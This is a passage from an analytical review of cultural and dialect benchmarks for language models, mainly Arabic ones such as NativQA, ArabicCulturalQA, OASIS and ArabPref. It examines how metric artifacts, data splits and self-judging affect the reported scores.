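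A change in style could produce this result. When an answer of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). The reference answers average about 35 words. A ten-word answer copied exactly from a reference of that length would score at most 0.08, while a 30-word one could reach 0.85. Llama's score could therefore have risen because it learned to write answers as long as the web extracts, even if it learned nothing about Doha or Dhaka.

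The Nepali results make this more plausible. Hasan and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved performance in Assamese and Nepali, and see their results as support for the idea that under-represented regions benefit more from local data. But all 561 Nepali pairs are in the test set, so Llama can't have learned facts about Kathmandu from Nepali examples during fine-tuning. It may have picked up something useful from the Hindi data.

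In the other languages, Llama may well have learned some local facts, but the test could not show whether that knowledge extends beyond the training material, because the team split the data by topic and not by search or source page. Two questions from the same "People also ask" box, with answers from the same page, could end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. A better test would keep all the questions from a page together and have people judge whether the answers are correct.

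### Could people write the questions instead?

The closest alternative that Hasan and colleagues discuss is BLEnD, a benchmark that a team led by Junho Myung published in 2024. According to *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), native speakers wrote its questions about food, sport, family, education, work and holidays without using search engines or language models. The organisers recruited at least five native speakers per language to answer them.

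NativQA keeps only questions that ask for facts, while BLEnD told its writers to avoid purely factual questions and ask about habits, such as when people in a region typically have dinner. Several residents can each answer that question, but no single web page is authoritative on it. BLEnD is therefore better for testing knowledge of customs, and NativQA for practical facts that someone might look up, such as whether a beach charges for entry.

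Hasan and colleagues argue that their method can collect data at a larger scale and with far less human effort than fully manual collection, and that web sources give the answers a documented basis. But the advantage in size is modest. MultiNativQA has about 64,000 pairs in seven languages, while BLEnD has about 52,500 in 13, including multiple-choice questions. NativQA also still needs people to check the questions, though not to write them, and the 1,400 hours of annotation come to about 80 seconds for each pair the team kept.

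The team responds that checking is optional and that a group short of money could check only the test set, but concedes that ensuring quality without people would be hard. Manual collection has proved easier to extend than the team's argument might suggest. For the 2026 contest, the organisers added 17 language-culture combinations to BLEnD and recruited five local speakers for each, all of whom had spent at least half their lives in the region.

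In *MSQA* (2026), native speakers write questions based on chosen sources in their own language, such as the National Diet Library of Japan, a French legal database or regional forums. Each answer still has a written source, but the topics don't depend on Google's ranking. This method takes more labour, and the choice of sources introduces its own bias.

### The public toolkit

In 2025, Alam and colleagues released the collection software as a toolkit that anyone can install. A user supplies seed queries and a location, and can choose Google, Bing or Yahoo as the search engine. The team tried it on 39 locations in 24 countries, again in seven languages, and collected over 300,000 question-and-answer pairs. The number of usable pairs is likely lower, since annotation and filtering had removed 59% of the pairs collected for MultiNativQA. A later version also collects images, audio and video,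 and has gathered about 312,000 images and 29,000 videos.

There is little public evidence that other groups have used the toolkit. In May 2026, Qatar Computing Research Institute's project page, *resources*, showed one star and no copies by other developers on the code-sharing site GitLab. The related datasets it listed, including spoken questions and questions about images, were the institute's own. The dataset has attracted more interest than the software, with 3,828 downloads by March 2026 according to its page, *MultiNativQA*, though the count does not show how people used the files. The dataset's licence rules out commercial use, so companies cannot freely use it to improve products for people in Doha or Dhaka.

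## What do later tests with dialects, speech and images add?

AraDiCE (2025) contains about 45,000 corrected translations, and its cultural questions cover the Gulf, Egypt and the Levant. Mousi and colleagues found that Jais and AceGPT, both built for Arabic, did better on the dialect tasks than multilingual models. Identifying, writing and translating dialects remained difficult. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a later benchmark, describes AraDiCE as the most comprehensive attempt at dialect testing until then, but criticizes it because most of it began as machine translation.

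### The same questions in dialect

Bhatti and Alam made dialects easier to compare by keeping the content of the questions the same. Their dataset, ArabicCulturalQA, starts from PalmX, a set of multiple-choice questions in MSA about the customs, history, food and notable people of 22 Arab countries. GPT-4.1 translated the questions into English and into Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi (North African) Arabic. It also rewrote them as open-ended questions, which a model has to answer in its own words. Bhatti and Alam filtered out questions that would have many right answers without the options. A hypothetical example is "Which of these dishes is Qatari?"

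The table gives the percentage of the 2,000 multiple-choice test questions that models answered correctly. The six open models include Fanar, ALLaM and NileChat, the three built for Arabic.

| Model | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Gulf | Maghrebi | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models (average) | 61.4 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 64.3 |
| Three Arabic models (average) | 66.9 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
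| GPT-4.1 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

The open models averaged two to four points lower in dialect than in MSA. GPT-4.1 had its lowest score in MSA and its highest in Maghrebi, while GPT-5 scored at most two points lower in any dialect than in MSA. Since each score has a margin of error of almost two points, neither GPT model clearly does worse in dialect. The paper's general finding that models "underperform on Arabic dialects" holds only for the open models.

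The open models average higher in English than in MSA only because of Falcon3-10B, which answered 46.1% of the questions correctly in MSA and 66.5% in English. The other five average 64.4% in MSA and 63.9% in English.

In this study, GPT-4.1 translated the questions, took the test and judged some of the open-ended answers. It may process its own Maghrebi wording better than a Moroccan's, which could explain why it did so well in that dialect and GPT-5 did not. Native speakers later edited all the dialect multiple-choice test questions, but the published scores predate their corrections. It is hard to guess how the corrections would change the scores, because fixing mistakes should make the questions clearer, but more natural dialect could be harder for a model trained mainly on MSA.

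### Why did the Arabic models lose their lead?

In MSA, the three Arabic models did better than Falcon and both Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a BERTScore of 0.55 in MSA, while the Arabic models averaged 0.50. Bhatti and Alam attribute this to the difficulty of generating an answer. This is plausible because a model may pick a Tunisian poet's name from a list of options but fail to produce it without the list.

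But the scores also depend heavily on wording. Qwen2.5-7B tied with GPT-4.1 at 0.55, although it scored 15 points lower on the multiple-choice questions. Its answers were probably worded more like the reference answers, since it is unlikely to contain as much knowledge as GPT-4.1. Falcon and the smaller Qwen model still scored below the Arabic models, so only one model overtook them.

In an experiment with ALLaM, BERTScore rose sharply without much change in answer quality. After fine-tuning on the open-ended questions, ALLaM's BERTScore in MSA rose from 0.49 to 0.76, but GPT-4.1's mark for its answers rose only from 5.50 to 6.02 out of 10. Before fine-tuning, ALLaM's English answers had its highest BERTScore and its lowest mark from GPT-4.1. These marks would have been a better basis for comparing the models, but the main results include them only for ALLaM. By that measure, ALLaM did have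 a dialect gap before fine-tuning, with 5.50 in MSA and between 4.80 and 4.97 in the dialects, and fine-tuning almost closed it.

Bhatti and Alam also trained ALLaM on step-by-step reasoning, which raised its average mark from 5.87 to 6.01. Its BERTScore fell from 0.72 to 0.67 because the answers became shorter and shared fewer words with the references.

### Spoken questions

People often speak to a phone instead of typing, which adds another source of error. In *SpokenNativQA*, Alam, Hasan and Chowdhury (2025) tested models on about 33,000 spoken questions with their answers. Twelve people recorded the Arabic questions and eleven the English ones, for about 30 hours of speech. There are far fewer different questions, with the *SpokenNativQA* dataset card listing up to 988 test items in Arabic and 2,322 in English. Their total is almost exactly a tenth of 33,000, so the 33,000 most likely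 includes about ten recordings of each question.

In most of the tests, speech recognition software first turned the recording into text, and a language model then answered the text. If the software gets the name of a beach near Doha wrong, the model answers a question about somewhere else, so answers were better when the transcripts were better. The software transcribed Arabic better than English, possibly because the Arabic speakers were using their first language and the English speakers their second. People who speak English as a second language are common in Doha, so the recordings are realistic, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from accent and how much from language.

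Some newer models process the sound directly, without a transcript. *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) reports results from a 2026 contest on spoken multiple-choice questions about pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 97.4% of questions correctly in English but only 78.0% in MSA. The speech recogniser Chirp-3 combined with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95.0% in English and 92.0% in MSA, but this changed the model as well as the method. Gemma 4 12B allows a cleaner comparison because it was tested with both methods. In MSA, it scored 50.0% when it processed the sound and picture together and 68.4% when it wrote a transcript first. Guessing would score about 33%.

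Transcripts also help in languages other than Arabic. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 23 languages. The version with a transcript beat the open models that process sound directly, but not all of the closed ones.

### Questions about pictures

*EverydayMMQA* (Alam, Shahroor and colleagues, 2025) extended the group's methods to photographs. Its dataset, OASIS, has 0.92 million images from 18 Arab countries and 14.8 million question-answer pairs. Each image comes with four questions (one open-ended, one multiple-choice and two true-or-false), and each question appears in English, MSA, Egyptian and Levantine. Speech is available only in English and MSA, because the team found no good software for synthesising dialect. Testing spoken MSA is a little artificial, since few people would ask everyday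 questions in it.

NativQA began with queries from residents, but OASIS relies on language models at nearly every step. Models proposed the topics, and a person reviewed them. GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude wrote the search queries, and GPT-4o removed those that seemed too loosely connected to the country. Google supplied the photographs, and a model wrote questions and answers from each one. Annotators checked the questions for 3,000 images from six countries.

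The team tested models with and without the image. These are the shares of multiple-choice questions that GPT-5 and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly:

| Model | Image | English | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | No | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Yes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

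The gain from adding the image is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because the questions came from the images and many answers are probably visible in them. Suppose the photograph shows a man pouring coffee from a brass pot, and the question is what he is holding. A model that can only guess without the picture may just need to recognise a coffee pot once it has the picture. A question about when a host stops refilling a guest's cup would test knowledge of the custom even with the picture in view.

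Without the image, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters outscored GPT-5 in MSA by 0.89 to 0.74. Greater knowledge of Arab countries is very unlikely to explain that lead. The model also judged 90% of one set of true-or-false statements correctly without the pictures they described. It had trained on about 2.75 million examples from the same pipeline, and probably learned how the question-writing models tend to phrase a right answer. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers without the image likely reflect "priors and heuristics", but they present the fine-tuned model's gains as higher accuracy on cultural knowledge.

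They also conclude that images substantially narrow the gap between MSA and the dialects, but GPT-5's multiple-choice scores do not support this. Its gap between MSA and Egyptian was 0.14 without the image and 0.16 with it. With the image, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 0.81 in Egyptian and 0.92 in Levantine. The questions themselves are the most likely reason that three strong models got the same scores. GPT-4.1 translated the questions into dialect, and translation errors could have made many of the Egyptian ones impossible to answer correctly.

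### Plausible statements that are false

A later study, *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026), deals with part of this problem by dropping every question that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without the image. Alam is one of its five authors, all at QCRI, so the study is the group's improvement on its own method, not an outside check. The dataset has 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two plausible false ones. For a photograph of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately.

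The study's measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR), which is how often a model that accepts the true statement also accepts at least one false one. If A is the share of images for which it accepts the true statement, and B the share for which it judges all three correctly, then:

CFHR = (A − B) / A

In MSA, Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements but judged all three correctly for only about 65% of the images, so its rate was 0.30. When models had to answer only "true" or "false", the rates were:

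| Model | English | MSA | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| AIN | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Mousi and colleagues report that the rate rises sharply in Arabic, especially in dialects, but while this is true of AIN, an Arabic-focused model, the rise is slight for Qwen and Fanar. In dialect, AIN did worse than random guessing, which would give a rate of 0.75. It accepted 97% of the true statements and 62% of the false ones, which looks more like a tendency to answer "true" than mistaken beliefs about Arab culture. Fanar had the opposite tendency, and its rate stayed low in dialect partly because it rejected 29% of the true statements. The team rightly warns against interpreting the rate on its own.

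The study also concludes that asking a model to reason before it answers "consistently increases" this kind of error. Fanar's error rate in dialect rose from 0.15 to 0.39, but Gemma's fell in English, MSA and the dialects. In one example, Qwen was given a picture of biryani and the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in the dish. Qwen identified the star anise but answered "false", reasoning that the spice belongs more to South and East Asian cooking. The study counts this as an error, although Qwen rejected the statement because of its claim about cuisine, which can't be checked from the picture.

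Newer models make far fewer of these errors, at least in MSA. On a version of the task from the 2026 contest, AlDahoul and Zaki measured a rate of zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash in both English and MSA, with accuracy of 97.2% and 96.4%. That version is easier because the model sees all three statements together and must pick the true one. It also leaves out the dialects.

### Reading a dialect and writing one

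Independent work supports the finding that strong models understand dialect well. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents ArabCulture-Dialogue, a test in which a model chooses the fitting reply from three. Most of the team works at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The test has 3,471 short conversations in both MSA and the dialects of 13 countries. OpenAI models drafted the conversations, and 26 native speakers rewrote and translated them.

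MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) gives the example of a visitor asking why a man is carrying an incense burner among the guests. The right reply is that he is perfuming them as a gesture of honour, and the wrong ones are that he is disinfecting the hall or staging a folk performance. In early drafts the right reply was often the longest, so the annotators rewrote all three to match in length and tone. Doing the same for OASIS might have made it harder to answer without the pictures.

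GPT-5 chose the fitting reply in 94.3% of the MSA conversations and 94.8% of the dialect ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94.2% and 93.9%. Most smaller models did worse in dialect, and some barely beat guessing in either variety. Fanar-1-9B's MSA score rose from 39.1% to 61.8% when the prompt named the country and region, so its low first score reflected missing context as well as missing knowledge. NativQA's prompts left out the city, so its scores may also understate what the models knew.

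Writing dialect was much harder. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, an automatic identifier matched the reply to the right country for 45% of GPT-5's attempts and 51% of Gemini's. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated its own dialect replies 0.956 out of 1. A user in Abu Dhabi could therefore get a fluent and culturally sensible answer that sounds Saudi. ArabicCulturalQA's multiple-choice questions cannot detect this fault because they only require the model to read the dialect.

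The 45% may be too low. MBZUAI reports a score of exactly zero for the UAE, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, even for GPT-5. This suggests that the identifier causes some of the low scores, perhaps because it gives neighbouring dialects the same label. If the 13 countries had equal weight, GPT-5 would average about 66% on the other nine.

### Is cultural knowledge the same as cultural alignment?

QCRI's papers use both senses of cultural alignment, local knowledge and local values. For AraDiCE, Mousi and colleagues adopted a definition of culture that refers to "worldviews and belief systems". In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation filter that checks two qualities, harmlessness and "cultural alignment". They also say that building the whole system in Qatar allows it to follow national values.

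Alam's later tests still mostly measure knowledge. In both ArabicCulturalQA and OASIS, the judge scores open-ended answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and faithfulness. None of these criteria directly measures whether an answer would offend the reader.

In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) describe ArabPref, an MBZUAI dataset about norms. It contains pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour in 22 countries, on subjects from table manners to business dress. Norms differ a great deal between these countries. On alcohol, the preferred answers range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal attitudes in Lebanon, with the UAE and Jordan in between, where drinking is accepted only in certain venues. GPT-5.4 answered 79.2% of multiple-choice questions about such norms correctly in English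 and 75.9% in Arabic.

There is a good case that a model needs cultural knowledge before it can respect cultural norms. A model that does not know that iftar ends a day of fasting might advise a guest to arrive early and start eating. Nor could it work out from general politeness that holding hands in public is acceptable in Beirut and unwelcome in Cairo. Facts are also easier to check, because evaluators can compare an answer with a source. Even ArabPref's multiple-choice questions partly test knowledge, because a model can identify what people in Oman prefer without following that preference when it gives advice.

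That last point is also the best reason to keep the two apart, because a test of facts would miss two kinds of mistake. A model may state the Saudi rules on alcohol correctly and still suggest a wine for dinner in Riyadh. It may also wrongly apply those rules to a Lebanese user and lecture them for requesting a wine.

Liang and colleagues offer some evidence that teaching models cultural facts does not reliably teach them norms. They fine-tuned models on Palm, a set of Arabic instructions and answers about culture. On the English questions about norms, Jais's score then fell from 49.6% to 40.4% and Qwen's from 63.3% to 63.0%. Training on ArabPref's pairs instead raised the scores to 52.6% and 67.0%. However, the difference may not be due to the data alone, because the training method also changed. With Palm the models learned to imitate answers, while with ArabPref they learned to favour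 one answer over another. In written replies, Palm training made Llama's answers more culturally appropriate in both Arabic and English, according to GPT-4o as judge, but made Jais's less so.

Measuring norms also requires deciding whose norms to count, a problem that Alam's tests largely avoid. ArabPref drew partly on travel blogs and embassies' advice to travellers, and native speakers then checked the test data. Such sources are more useful for learning what visitors should avoid than for learning where residents disagree, and a single preferred behaviour for Qatar fits badly with Doha, where most residents are foreigners. ArabPref can include questions that ask for an opinion, which NativQA's annotators would have rejected, but it has to mark a single answer as correct.
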